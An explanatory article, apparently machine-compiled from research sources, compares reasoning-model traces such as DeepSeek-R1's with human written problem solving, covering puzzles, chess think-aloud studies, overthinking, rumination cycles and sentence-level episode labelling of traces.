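# Exhaustive search and overthinking in reasoning-model traces, compared with human written problem solving

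## The two kinds of written reasoning and how they can be compared

A reasoning model is a language model trained to reason at length in writing before it answers. This written reasoning is called its trace. People also write while they solve problems, on scratch paper or in the margin of an exam, and a trace looks familiar at first sight because language models learn from human text. The trace restates the question, tries an approach, breaks off with a "wait" and tries another. But it can run to thousands of words where a person would write a few lines. Some of that length is exhaustive search, in which the model goes through possible cases one after another, and some is overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping.

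*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) includes a small example from DeepSeek-R1, an open model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In this exercise for schoolchildren, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. A person working on paper would probably write 2 + 1 = 3. The model reaches 3 early in its trace, then rechecks what "half that much" refers to and looks for another reading of the sentence, getting 3 each time. It then considers whether the phrase could mean half of the total, rejects that on grammatical grounds, and gets 3 again.

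Models read and write text in units called tokens. By OpenAI's rule of thumb, a token is about three quarters of an English word. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a model's reasoning for one response can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Twenty thousand tokens is about 15,000 words, which would take 100 minutes to read aloud at an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute.

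Developers build a reasoning model in two main stages. First, a network learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text, much of it written by people (14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on). In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each update makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives answer matching and code execution as examples of these checks. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes R1-Zero, an experimental model trained with a bare version of this process. Its reward depended on a correct final answer and a fixed format, with the working before the answer, but not on the content of the working. R1-Zero's traces grew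 longer as training went on.

R1 itself had more human help, because Guo and colleagues trained it on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-like style before its reinforcement learning. Marjanović and colleagues therefore warn that R1's reasoning may look human in good part because its training data was selected and corrected. This makes a "hmm" in an R1 trace weak evidence about the procedure that produced it.

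### A puzzle with four numbers

In the Game of 24, a player tries to make 24 from four numbers, using each once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Each move replaces two numbers with the result of combining them. If the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8, for example, adding the two 8s leaves 4, 7 and 16. After three moves one number remains, and the attempt succeeds if that number is 24.

The search space is everything a player can reach in this way from the start. It is small here. There are six pairs of numbers and at most six results for each (a sum, a product, two differences, two quotients), so there are at most 36 first moves. There are then at most 18 second moves and 6 last ones, which gives no more than 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 complete sequences of moves, many of them duplicates. Enumeration means going through these sequences one by one. It finds every solution and requires no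 idea of where one might be.

A player with some feeling for numbers may instead notice that 7 − 4 = 3 and 3 × 8 = 24, then see that an 8 is left over. Giving up that line and returning to an earlier point is backtracking. The player may also consider 8 × 8 = 64, decide that 4 and 7 can't bring it down to 24, and drop it without going further. This is called pruning, and it saves work at the risk of discarding a solution. Here the player loses nothing, because no line through 64 reaches 24.

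Next the player might work backwards, noticing that 24 is 4 × 6 and looking for a way to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8. One way is 7 − 8 ÷ 8, because 8 ÷ 8 = 1 and 7 − 1 = 6. Commitment is settling on 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) and no longer considering anything else. Self-verification is rechecking the arithmetic, and a restart is going back to the four original numbers to begin again, by the same method or a new one.

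Overthinking is continued reasoning that adds nothing to the answer or makes it worse. A player is overthinking if they check the sum three more times after already checking it, or if they look for a second solution when one is enough, even though a second exists (7 × 8 − 4 × 8 also works). Overthinking is easy to identify here because a single check is conclusive. With a long proof or a count of arrangements, a solver cannot be sure that the answer is right, so another check may be worthwhile. An observer who already knows the answer will therefore identify overthinking more easily than the solver could have.

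### What people leave behind

Researchers have three kinds of records of human problem solving, all incomplete. One is the finished solution, which for the puzzle above is a single line, 4 × (7 − 8 ÷ 8) = 24. It omits the leftover 8 and the 64. Journal proofs and textbook answers also leave out the false starts, because readers want the result and the reasons for it. Comparing a model's trace with a textbook answer would therefore give the false impression that people hardly search.

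Scratch paper records some of a player's search. It might show 3 × 8 = 24 crossed out, but it won't show the 64 if the player rejected it at a glance, and it seldom shows how long the player paused between lines. People also differ in how much they write down, and some would leave out a step like 8 ÷ 8 = 1.

The human record closest to a reasoning-model trace is a think-aloud protocol, a transcript of what a person says while solving a problem. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected such transcripts from 640 people playing the Game of 24. A voice detector checked every 20 seconds that participants were talking and prompted those who were quiet, but 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the task. Transcripts can also miss some reasoning because speech is slower than thought, so a player can reject several moves in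 the time it takes to name one. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that verbal reports may leave out things a participant considered.

Participants who thought aloud also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7 for a comparison group who worked without that instruction. They solved 49% of the problems and the comparison group solved 53%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Both groups found much the same problems hard and easy, so talking seems to slow people down without changing how they search. This supports using the transcripts as a record of human search, although a similar pattern of difficulty does not prove that the steps were the same.

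Comparing human transcripts with model traces requires a common form. Wurgaft and colleagues turned each transcript into a graph in which every point is a set of available numbers and every link is an operation. A question like "can I make 6?" becomes a link running backwards from the goal. A language model coded the transcripts, and it agreed with human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The same kind of graph could describe a model's trace on the same puzzle, making it possible to count how many lines of search each solver started and how often each returned to a point already visited. The graph leaves out some remarks that guide a search without being moves in it. Wurgaft and colleagues give the example "There has to be some multiplication here".

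Length is a poor basis for comparing a model's trace with a person's written work. People use paper to support reasoning they do largely in their heads, while a model has little room for such silent work. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a model that answers in a single pass as having no scratch work, no checking and no chance to change approach halfway. A model does those things in the trace, so it has to spell out steps that a person would never write down. Traces are still incomplete, because the network computes a great deal in producing each token and none of that appears as text. Marjanović and colleagues use "thought" as a technical term for R1's working and do not assume it resembles human thought.

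### Scaled human strategy or machine strategy

A model is following a *scaled human strategy* if a person with more paper, time and patience would produce much the same working. It is following a *machine strategy* if a person would not produce that working however much of these they had.

The length of a trace alone doesn't show whether a model is using a scaled human strategy or a machine strategy. The players in the Game of 24 study had three minutes for each puzzle. Someone with a free afternoon and a good reason to succeed might well write out all 36 first moves for 4, 7, 8 and 8, so even enumeration is compatible with a scaled human strategy, if people use it when they have enough time and paper. A difference that persists under those conditions would be evidence for a machine strategy. For example, a model might keep repeating a check that can no longer reveal anything new. The robe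 exercise suggests a machine strategy, since nobody needs more paper to work out 2 + 1, though an anxious pupil might do something similar.

How closely people's written reasoning resembles a model's depends largely on why people prune lines of reasoning. If they do it mainly because they cannot hold many in memory, writing on paper removes that limit, and a patient person's written work should become more like the model's. If they prune because they judge some lines not worth pursuing, they should keep doing so however much paper they have. The resemblance may also vary between parts of problem solving. For example, a model could choose which lines to pursue much as people do, but decide when to stop in a way no person would.

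Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero without human demonstrations because, they argue, training a model to replicate human thought caps its performance at the level of the examples and "prevents the exploration of superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". Whether R1-Zero developed such pathways is an empirical question, and the model had already learned to predict human text before this training.

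The distinction matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. One argument for systems that imitate people is that we know roughly how careful people reason and where they tend to go wrong. If a system reasoned the same way but for longer, it could take on problems too large for one person, and we could give it some of the trust we place in a careful colleague. No individual could redo work of that size, so this trust depends on the system's written notes extending the human procedure. If the notes have replaced that procedure with another, agreement between the system and a person on small problems is much weaker evidence about large ones.

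The argument is weaker where a program can check the result, since a correct proof is correct however its author found it, and stronger for plans and judgements that no program can check. It also matters for supervision, because someone who reads a trace as a colleague's notes will take a repeated check as a sign of doubt. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1 re-examined points about which it had just expressed confidence. They conclude that this re-examination does not reflect faithful monitoring of its own progress, as it would in people.

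### Which traces outsiders can read

Most studies of traces use open models, because the leading companies do not publish the raw traces of their best models. OpenAI demonstrated the potential of reasoning models with o1 but hid its traces, so researchers could not study such traces widely until DeepSeek released R1.

Access to the reasoning traces of some commercial models has since narrowed. An older Anthropic documentation page, *extended thinking*, says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full trace and that the Claude 4 models switched to summaries. Anthropic's customers now never receive the raw trace. A separate model writes the summary, and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, return it only if the customer asks. OpenAI's guide from the period when GPT-5.5 was its main model also describes withholding the raw trace and offering summaries on request. OpenAI cites safety as the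 reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes similar summaries. OpenAI's open model is an exception, and *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers what to do with its raw trace.

A summary of a reasoning trace is a poor substitute for the full trace when studying overthinking, because it keeps the main ideas and would drop repetition such as a fourth check of the same sum. Token counts often remain available, so researchers can study the length of a hidden trace without seeing its content. Even these counts need careful interpretation, because "thinking on" means very different amounts of work at different companies. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models the same moral dilemmas with their thinking modes on. The average reasoning length ranged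 from 33 tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, though these figures are no guide to reasoning length in mathematics. Madur could obtain full traces for Qwen and DeepSeek, while Anthropic and OpenAI supplied summaries.

Most findings about traces therefore come from R1, the Qwen models and their relatives, and may not hold for the strongest closed systems of 2026. They also do not hold for every open model. When Marjanović and colleagues extended their analysis to two later models, Qwen3 reasoned much as R1 does, but gpt-oss, the only OpenAI model whose reasoning they could read, followed a very different pattern.

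## How people search with paper

Someone working on a puzzle with pencil and paper usually tries a few approaches and never considers the rest. Whether more paper would broaden the search depends on whether memory or judgement keeps it narrow. Psychologists were recording people solving such problems before the Second World War, and the best-known theory based on such recordings attributes the narrow search mainly to memory.

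### Slow steps and a small memory

Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving* treats a person as a slow machine that does one thing at a time and can hold about seven symbols in short-term memory. Long-term memory is practically unlimited and quick to consult, but storing something new there takes 5 to 10 seconds. Judging by think-aloud transcripts, a person goes through about ten states of knowledge a minute. A state is whatever the solver knows about the problem at that moment and can recall in a fraction of a second.

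At ten states a minute, a person can't practically search a space of a few thousand states. The Game of 24 has up to 3,888 sequences of moves, and trying them all at that speed would take up to six and a half hours. The think-aloud study of the game allowed three minutes, enough time to visit about 30 states.

People therefore rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out a promising part of the space without guaranteeing that the solution is there. A common one is means-ends analysis, in which the solver compares the present state with the goal and looks for a step that reduces the difference. For example, a player who has made a 3 and wants 24 looks for an 8. Other heuristics are simple judgements of a state. For instance, people proving theorems in logic often refused to continue from an expression because it was "too complicated to work with".

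The size of a search space hardly matters when people have a good heuristic, but without one they struggle even in a small space. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a pile of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. With four discs there are only 81 arrangements, yet adults have to work at it. With five there are 243, and most people find the puzzle very difficult. Simon and Newell take this as a sign of how little trial and error people are capable of, or are willing to endure, but don't decide which. Paper might help people do more trial and error, but it wouldn't make them more willing to endure it.

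### A sum made of letters

The cryptarithm that Simon and Newell used shows how selective search works on paper. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the solver has to find the digits that make the sum correct:

```
  D O N A L D
+ G E R A L D
-------------
  R O B E R T
```

The usual hint is that D = 5, which leaves nine digits for nine letters, or 9! = 362,880 possible assignments. Simon and Newell estimate that someone testing five assignments a minute would need a month. That is about right if the person works around the clock and finds the solution halfway through. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less.

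They do so by working on whichever column leaves the fewest options. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 and 1 carries to the next column. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again, so adding E and any carry must leave the last digit unchanged. E is therefore either 0 with no carry or 9 with a carry of 1. T is already 0, so E = 9. This rules out 35,280 of the 40,320 remaining assignments without the solver having to check any of them. The other letters follow in much the same way.

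| Deduction | Reason | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 5 + 5 = 10, carry 1 | 40,320 |
| E = 9 | O + E, plus any carry, ends in O | 5,040 |
| R = 7 | L + L + 1 is odd, and 5 + G + 1 = R | 720 |
| A = 4 | A + A, plus any carry, ends in 9 | 120 |
| L = 8 | L + L + 1 ends in 7 and has to carry 1 | 24 |
| G = 1 | 5 + G + 1 = 7 | 6 |
| N = 6, B = 3, O = 2 | N + 7 = B + 10 | 1 |

The answer is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. By the last row only the digits 2, 3 and 6 remain, and a solver who misses the final deduction can write out the six ways of placing them.

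Successful solvers find the letters in roughly this order. Simon and Newell count that as evidence for a serial solver with a small memory, but they also point out that the order comes from the sum itself. Capable solvers adapt to a task, so their steps mostly reflect its structure, and their own limits appear only when the task strains them. Likewise, a reasoning model that fills in T, then E, then R may be working as a person does, or it may be following the only easy route through the sum. Choices that the task leaves open are better evidence, such as which of several equally good lines a solver tries first and what it does after a failure.

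### What the paper remembers

In the cryptarithm, the solver replaces each letter with its digit as soon as the digit is known. The written sum then holds everything learned so far, which frees the solver's short-term memory for the next column. Each digit is definite when it is written, so the solver has no failed guesses to remember. Simon and Newell add that people make slips, so solvers still sometimes need to go back and fix something.

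Paper ought to make the largest difference when people return to an earlier state of a problem. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, notes that people distinguish continuing from the newest state, which feels like progress, from returning to an old one, which feels like failure. For a simple search program, the two are the same operation, because it picks the next state from a list regardless of its age. VanLehn adds that the states a person can return to depend mostly on the kind of memory available, and that scratch paper keeps more of them available than a person can hold in their head.

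A search program can keep every state it has reached on such a list and always continue from the most promising one. Simon and Newell call this scan-and-search. A program called MATER used it to find forced checkmates, apparently more efficiently than it could have with the method people use. Yet Simon and Newell never saw people organise a search this way, in chess or in the other tasks they studied. They explain that a person would have to spend a great deal of time memorising the positions already visited.

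By that reasoning, a person with paper could keep a list of earlier states and search as the program does. Simon and Newell watched people who had their current state written in front of them. These people nearly always continued from that state and backed up only when they were in serious trouble. This suggests that paper alone doesn't make people search broadly. But the written record in those tasks preserved the current state, not a list of all the earlier ones, so the observation doesn't show what people would do with a complete list and plenty of time.

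### Chess players thinking aloud

The most careful counts of human search come from chess. Players in these studies had no scratch paper, but the board served part of the same purpose by keeping the starting position in view. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, De Groot (1965) analysed transcripts he collected between 1938 and 1943. His subjects ranged from ordinary club players to two world champions. He showed them an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament.

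In the chess position De Groot used most, the rules allowed 56 moves. The average player considered 4.8 of them, and all 19 players together mentioned only 22. The other positions gave similar results. Across 46 transcripts, players spent about 15 minutes on each decision and started afresh about nine times, each time taking a first move and working through its consequences. They considered only four or five different first moves, so roughly half of the starts went back to a move they had already examined.

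Some players returned to the same move immediately. In 29 of the 46 transcripts, a player came back to a move after looking at another one, and only two transcripts contained no return of either sort. One master spent 30 minutes on a position and made 21 starts on just seven moves. De Groot concluded that going back and forth happened to anyone when the position was hard, and was not a habit of hesitant people.

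A player who returned to a move usually searched it further than before, which de Groot called progressive deepening. Players began by getting their bearings, then tried a sample line or two for each idea, then investigated the serious candidates, and finally tried to prove that their choice was right. They needed much less evidence to put a move aside early on than they did later. One master looked at the same rook move in all four phases and tried to prove it was right only after a line that included it had turned out well.

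Players rarely had a complete proof for their chosen move. Where the argument had gaps, they relied on a feeling that the move was good, or sometimes on plain preference. De Groot regards much of this as sensible. A player who thinks a move is probably best and can't do much harm has little reason to spend another ten minutes proving it when harder decisions may follow.

In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, Newell and Simon (1964) followed a single decision step by step, recording a college club player as he talked through a position with 56 legal moves. He spoke for almost 17 minutes at 115 words a minute, or about 1,900 words. Some model traces are about that long, so length alone would not distinguish him from a model.

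After listing the threats on both sides, he considered taking a knight with his bishop, and by the fifth minute he thought that this won a piece for a pawn. He then looked for something better, going through five other ideas in 85 seconds, but found nothing. He returned to the bishop move, tested less obvious replies, and decided nine minutes in that it gained nothing. Next he pictured a position in which he would have checkmate and looked for what prevented it, which led him to the bishop move again. He went through the opponent's possible recaptures and chose the move after 16 minutes and 20 seconds.

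The transcript contains 64 positions, including the one on the board. He started 23 lines from eight different first moves and rarely branched within a line. He needed a new move for one side or the other at 53 points within these lines, and at 43 of them he came up with only one. He returned to the board after almost every line, so he had to keep only one imagined position in mind. If he lost track, he could look at the board and start over, losing only that attempt.

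Newell and Simon found no evidence that anyone considered more than a hundred positions in 15 minutes of chess analysis. Players don't mention everything they see, but Newell and Simon doubted that a full count could be more than double the estimate. Chess programs of the time examined from 50 to 800,000 positions.

### Why people drop a line

The player who considers five moves out of 56 has pruned in two ways. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, separates preferences, which favour one step over another before the solver has seen where either leads, from evaluations, which judge an outcome and determine whether to go on or back up. A typical player never mentioned 51 of the moves, either because of preferences or because the player didn't notice them, and evaluated only the few that remained. Most human pruning therefore leaves no trace in a transcript or on scratch paper.

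Transcripts do show players evaluating moves. De Groot found that players dropped a move when its results fell short of the best they hoped for, and dropped it faster when the shortfall was large. For example, they abandoned a line that lost a piece sooner than one that gave up a slight advantage in position. Newell and Simon summarise their player's habit as "Stay with a winner, switch off a loser." This rule fitted 16 of the 21 episodes to which it applied, and one bad result was enough to make him switch.

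Effort mattered as well. One master put aside a promising capture to look at another move, remarking that if the other move proved stronger, he would not have to work out all the variations of the capture. De Groot calls this economy of thought. It is an informal version of weighing the value of computation, which is the expected benefit of another step of thinking minus the effort it takes. A larger memory would not have changed his reasoning, because he was avoiding the work of calculating the variations, and that work would be much the same on paper.

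Huys and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied pruning under more controlled conditions. Their participants learned to move between a small number of states, winning or losing money with each move, and then planned sequences of moves to earn as much as possible. People tended to stop considering a sequence once it ran into a large loss, even when later gains would have made it the best choice. Huys and colleagues describe this as a reflex. It saves effort, but it does not depend on judging a sequence to be poor, since it also cuts off good ones. People may therefore stop for reasons other than memory or judgement.

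Knowledge decides which lines a player starts to explore. De Groot compared five grandmasters with five experts, the class below master, on the position with 56 moves. The grandmasters' deepest lines averaged 6.8 single moves and the experts' 6.6. Counting the moves of both sides, a grandmaster mentioned 35 on average and an expert 31. By these counts the two groups searched about the same amount, but the grandmasters explored better lines. Four of them chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

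De Groot tested this explanation by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to reconstruct it. Over 14 positions, a grandmaster and a master each scored 93% of the available points, an expert 68% and a weaker player 51%. Each level had only one player, and De Groot himself was the master. Still, the gap between the master and the expert is large, and it fits his view that strong players see familiar groups of pieces where others see individual pieces.

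De Groot's finding about depth has not held everywhere. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) had people play a four-in-a-row game on a small board. They fitted a computer model of search to the players' moves and estimated that stronger players looked further ahead. The two results are less opposed than they seem, because both studies had limits. De Groot had ten players and one position, and the deepest lines ran from 5 to 10 moves among the grandmasters and from 3 to 10 among the experts, so he could easily have missed a moderate difference. Van Opheusden and colleagues had far more data, but they inferred depth from the players' moves and had no record of what the players considered. Experience seems to improve the choice of lines and, at least in some games, to lengthen them too. Neither result suggests that experts come closer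 to trying everything.

### When people commit too early

A narrow search fails badly when it starts from a wrong reading of the problem. VanLehn gave people a puzzle about three men, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, who must cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. A 60-year-old man answered at once that they would need two trips, because they weighed 400 pounds in total and the boat could carry 200 at a time. Asked how the boat got back after the first trip, he supposed there was a system of ropes. He gave up this reading only when the experimenter told him to assume someone had to row. A nine-year-old girl who had pictured the boat going back and forth solved the puzzle in about two minutes without having to backtrack.

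The man had committed himself to the wrong version of the problem, so rechecking his arithmetic, which was correct, would not have helped him. The right version can sometimes make search unnecessary. Simon and Newell give the example of a tennis tournament with 109 players in which every loser goes out. Each match eliminates one player and 108 have to go, so every arrangement takes exactly 108 matches, and a solver looking for the smallest possible number doesn't need to compare ways of pairing the players. The mutilated checkerboard, a puzzle about covering a board with dominoes, is a better-known problem of this kind.

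Mathematics students often commit early to one approach. In *Mathematical Problem Solving* (1985), Alan Schoenfeld describes recordings of students working on unfamiliar problems. Many read the problem, quickly chose an approach and kept at it until their time ran out, without asking whether it was working. A mathematician he recorded working on a geometry problem instead spent much of his time making sense of the problem before calculating anything, and kept commenting on how his solution was going. The mathematician had plenty of ideas that would have led nowhere, but he tested them briefly and dropped most of them.

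The students and the mathematician differed in how readily they dropped a line of reasoning once they had started it. Counting completed lines would miss this difference, because both followed few to the end. Short written work is also not always a sign of good judgement. Some of it comes from people who stopped looking too soon, and a model that considers more alternatives than they did may be correcting a human fault. Researchers have since used Schoenfeld's division of a solution into episodes, such as analysing and verifying, to describe model traces.

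### Thousands of attempts at the Game of 24

Chess transcripts come from a few dozen people with an unusual skill. Ohlsson still regards heuristic search as the core of what psychologists know about how people solve unfamiliar problems, but he calls the theory seriously incomplete because it does not explain where people's search strategies come from. He also criticises the method because researchers laboriously worked out one person's strategy at a time and had no systematic way to combine the results.

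Wurgaft and colleagues tried to remove that obstacle in their study of the Game of 24. After exclusions, they had 4,947 attempts by 541 people. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, coded each transcript as a search graph. A program then checked for mistakes, such as an operation on a number that the player didn't have, and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times. Coding all the attempts this way took less than two hours and cost $74. Two of the researchers needed a little over eight hours each to code 50 attempts, so coding them all by hand would have taken about 816 hours.

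To check the coding, the researchers counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's. None of the seven language models tested matched the agreement between the two human coders, but the closest ones usually caught the main features, including the path to the solution. Their graphs are good enough for studying patterns across thousands of attempts. A single graph is less reliable, and counts of small details, such as brief returns to an earlier state, may be inaccurate.

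Players' searches had much in common. The researchers measured how closely players' sequences of operations clustered on the same puzzle, and compared them with those of a program that made the same number of random legal moves. The players' sequences clustered much more. The difference was largest for sequences of two and three operations, so players shared short routes through the puzzle as well as a preference for particular operations. They used addition most, followed closely by multiplication and subtraction, and division far less.

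Neglecting division hurt the players' results. Twenty-nine puzzles could be solved only by dividing, and players succeeded in 20% of their attempts at these, against 59% for the others. Of those who failed on a division puzzle, 47% never tried dividing, though they had three minutes and only four operations to consider. Limited memory can hardly explain the omission, since it takes little memory to remember that division exists. These players would have done better if they had made a habit of listing the four operations and trying each.

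Working backwards from 24 was also rare. Players set a subgoal, such as making a 6 to go with a 4, in only 9% of attempts, and 58% of players never did so. Attempts with one subgoal succeeded 65% of the time, and those with none 53%. This advantage is uncertain because it became weaker or disappeared when other language models coded the transcripts.

Players who failed had tried more operations than players who succeeded. Each attempt ended as soon as the player found a solution, so those who failed had more time to try operations. We therefore can't conclude from the higher count that broad search is a sign of poor search. Likewise, when a reasoning model produces a long trace and a wrong answer, the trace may be long because the problem was hard.

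### Cases that people do write out

People enumerate on paper when the conditions suit them. In Sudoku, for example, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that each row, column and three-by-three box contains the digits 1 to 9 once. Many solvers write small digits in each empty cell to list every number that could still go there. A full set of these marks can run to hundreds of digits.

The marks are bearable because each one takes little effort and the list only gets shorter. Placing a 7 removes the candidate 7 from up to 20 other cells, and unless the solver has guessed, those candidates never need to be restored. The solver also lists options for single cells, not possible grids, because there are far too many grids to list. The solver has nothing to remember between marks, so they can leave the puzzle for a day and continue from the page.

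A solver who guesses, trying one of two candidates to see whether it leads to a contradiction, must be able to undo everything that followed from the guess. Some people switch to a different colour of pencil or copy the grid so that they don't have to remember its earlier state. Many still dislike guessing and will spend a long time looking for a deduction that avoids it.

Proofs by cases work under similar conditions. Suppose someone wants to show that no square number ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8. There are infinitely many square numbers, but the last digit of a square depends only on the last digit of the number being squared, so ten cases are enough. Squaring the digits from 0 to 9 gives the endings 0, 1, 4, 9, 6, 5, 6, 9, 4 and 1, which completes the proof. Each case takes one short calculation, none affects any other, and the writer can easily see that the list is complete. After that, the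 only reason to go through the cases again is to check for mistakes.

The important step came before the list, when the solver reduced infinitely many numbers to ten. In the cryptarithm, too, deduction first cut 362,880 assignments to six, few enough to write out. A question about the last two digits of a square would have a hundred cases. A patient person could write them all down in an afternoon, but many would first look for a way to shorten the list. Numbers that differ by 50 have squares with the same last two digits, as do numbers that add up to 50, so only 26 cases need to be checked.

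## What a long trace is made of

A reasoning model's trace seldom has an obvious end, whereas a person writing out cases on paper can usually see when the list is complete. The trace's parts do come in a regular order, which Marjanović and colleagues identified by reading DeepSeek-R1's traces.

R1 begins by restating the problem, typically ending with a sentence that starts "I need to find". It then breaks the problem into parts and works through them to an interim answer. Marjanović and colleagues call this stage the bloom cycle. R1 then goes through reconstruction cycles, in which it reconsiders something from the bloom cycle, often starting with "Wait" or "Alternatively", and sometimes reaches a different answer. The trace ends with a statement of confidence and the final answer.

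People often start with a quick guess or settle on a plan before calculating, whereas R1 rarely guesses and does its planning while it calculates. R1 also checks its work during the reconstruction cycles, so the last stage adds little beyond the statement of confidence.

Marjanović and colleagues measured the stages in 100 traces from each of four tasks: mathematics, questions with a possibly misleading passage, grammatically confusing sentences, and harmful requests. GPT-4o marked where each stage began and ended, and the researchers inspected its work. R1 used about the same amount of text to state the goal in every task. The traces differed in length mainly because some had far more reconstruction than others.

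In mathematics, the bloom cycle was usually the longest, and later cycles tended to get shorter. A longer cycle appeared after roughly every five cycles, though the spacing varied widely between problems.

### Eight people at a round table

One of R1's traces illustrates these cycles. The problem is to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together, with rotations counted as the same seating. R1 treats the three friends as a block. The block and the other five people can sit around the table in 5! = 120 orders, and the friends can sit in 3! = 6 orders within the block, which gives 720 seatings. R1 has this correct answer by the end of the bloom cycle.

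In cycle 2, R1 tries fixing Pierre's seat instead and gets 2 × 120 = 240. That counts only the seatings with Pierre between his two friends. Including those with him at either end of the group of three gives 720 again. R1 misses the end positions at this point, and the trace includes a question about which answer is correct. In cycle 13, R1 gets 240 again and the same question reappears. In cycle 18 it starts on a new formula and drops it almost at once, and in cycle 20 it fixes Pierre's seat again and gets 480.

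Marjanović and colleagues use "rumination" for short cycles like the thirteenth, which return to an idea the model has already examined. They call a cycle a "re-bloom" when R1 instead follows a new breakdown of the problem through to an answer. These longer cycles are more common early in a trace.

De Groot's chess players also returned to moves they had already considered, in about half of their fresh starts, but they usually searched the move further than before. R1's thirteenth cycle only repeats the calculation from the second. A player who kept getting two different values for a move would presumably look for the reason.

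Marjanović and colleagues measured rumination across many traces by counting how often five-word sequences recurred. Traces for harder mathematics problems had more repetition and a less varied vocabulary. The measure is rough, because a careful solver also has to restate expressions, and longer texts have more room for repetition. Repetition also varied between tasks independently of the time R1 spent on reconstruction, so a trace with a lot of reconstruction isn't necessarily repetitive.

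Repeating the cycles could still be useful. Having a model solve a problem many times separately and taking the most common answer is an established way to improve accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that the cycles may do something similar within a single trace. However, the technique depends on the attempts being different from one another, and R1's cycles are often near copies. The researchers also couldn't tell what determines the number of cycles, or how R1 selects an answer when the cycles produce different ones.

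A reasoning model can solve a problem without such cycles. Marjanović and colleagues asked Qwen3 and gpt-oss to evaluate a simple function at three points and add the results, which sum to 14/3. Qwen3 found the sum, added the numbers again, recalculated all three values, added them once more and then rechecked the signs. The gpt-oss trace contains only the three values and their sum.

### Sorting sentences by what they do

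Reading traces closely reveals their structure, but comparing many models requires a way of counting, which Schoenfeld's episodes provide. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to label all 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote on 100 olympiad-level problems. Its method, ThinkARM, has Schoenfeld's seven categories and an eighth for stating the answer.

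GPT-5 labelled the sentences. On a test set of 7,067 sentences that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 86% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 out of a possible 1. GPT-5 matched the human label for 91% of exploring sentences and 87% of verifying ones, but for only 72% of monitoring sentences, in which the solver hesitates or comments on its progress.

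The table compares R1 with GPT-4o, an older model that answers without a long trace. The figures are averages per problem, and R1's include its final write-up.

| Episode | What the sentence does | R1, share | R1, tokens | GPT-4o, share | GPT-4o, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Repeats the question | 3.5% | 321 | 8.5% | 59 |
| Analyse | Recalls theory, works out relationships | 30.8% | 2,844 | 22.7% | 156 |
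| Plan | Announces the next step | 5.7% | 524 | 13.0% | 89 |
| Implement | Carries out a step | 36.4% | 3,363 | 40.8% | 281 |
| Explore | Tries out ideas and guesses | 9.2% | 852 | 2.6% | 18 |
| Verify | Judges whether something is correct | 10.2% | 940 | 4.8% | 33 |
| Monitor | Hesitates or takes stock | 1.5% | 142 | 0.8% | 5 |
| Answer | States the answer | 2.9% | 265 | 6.9% | 48 |
| All | | | 9,250 | | 690 |

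R1 wrote 13 times as much text as GPT-4o overall, but 28 times as much verification and 47 times as much exploration. GPT-4o wrote 18 tokens of exploration per problem, or about one sentence.

Qwen3-32B allows a cleaner comparison, because the same model can run with its reasoning mode on or off. Turning the mode on raised its average length from 2,649 tokens to 12,931. Tokens used for exploring rose from 26 to 1,495, and tokens used for verifying rose from 91 to 1,363.

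Even so, two thirds of R1's text consists of analysing and implementing, which any worked solution contains. This seems to conflict with the finding that R1's length comes from its reconstruction cycles, probably because ThinkARM labels one sentence at a time. When a model checks a result by recalculating it, ThinkARM can label the lines of arithmetic as implementing and only the verdict at the end as verifying. The 10% for verifying therefore probably understates how much of the trace is checking.

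The researchers knew of this difficulty from an earlier project. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labelled 38 of R1's answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. It labelled paragraphs as well as sentences, so that a plan made in the middle of a check would still count as part of the check. ThinkARM dropped the paragraph labels to simplify large comparisons.

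Li and colleagues also applied ThinkARM to 50 much easier school problems. R1 spent 8% of its tokens on verifying these, slightly less than on the olympiad problems. Qwen3-32B spent 56%, compared with 11% on the olympiad problems. With its reasoning mode off, it did no verifying on the school problems.

### Between exploring and checking

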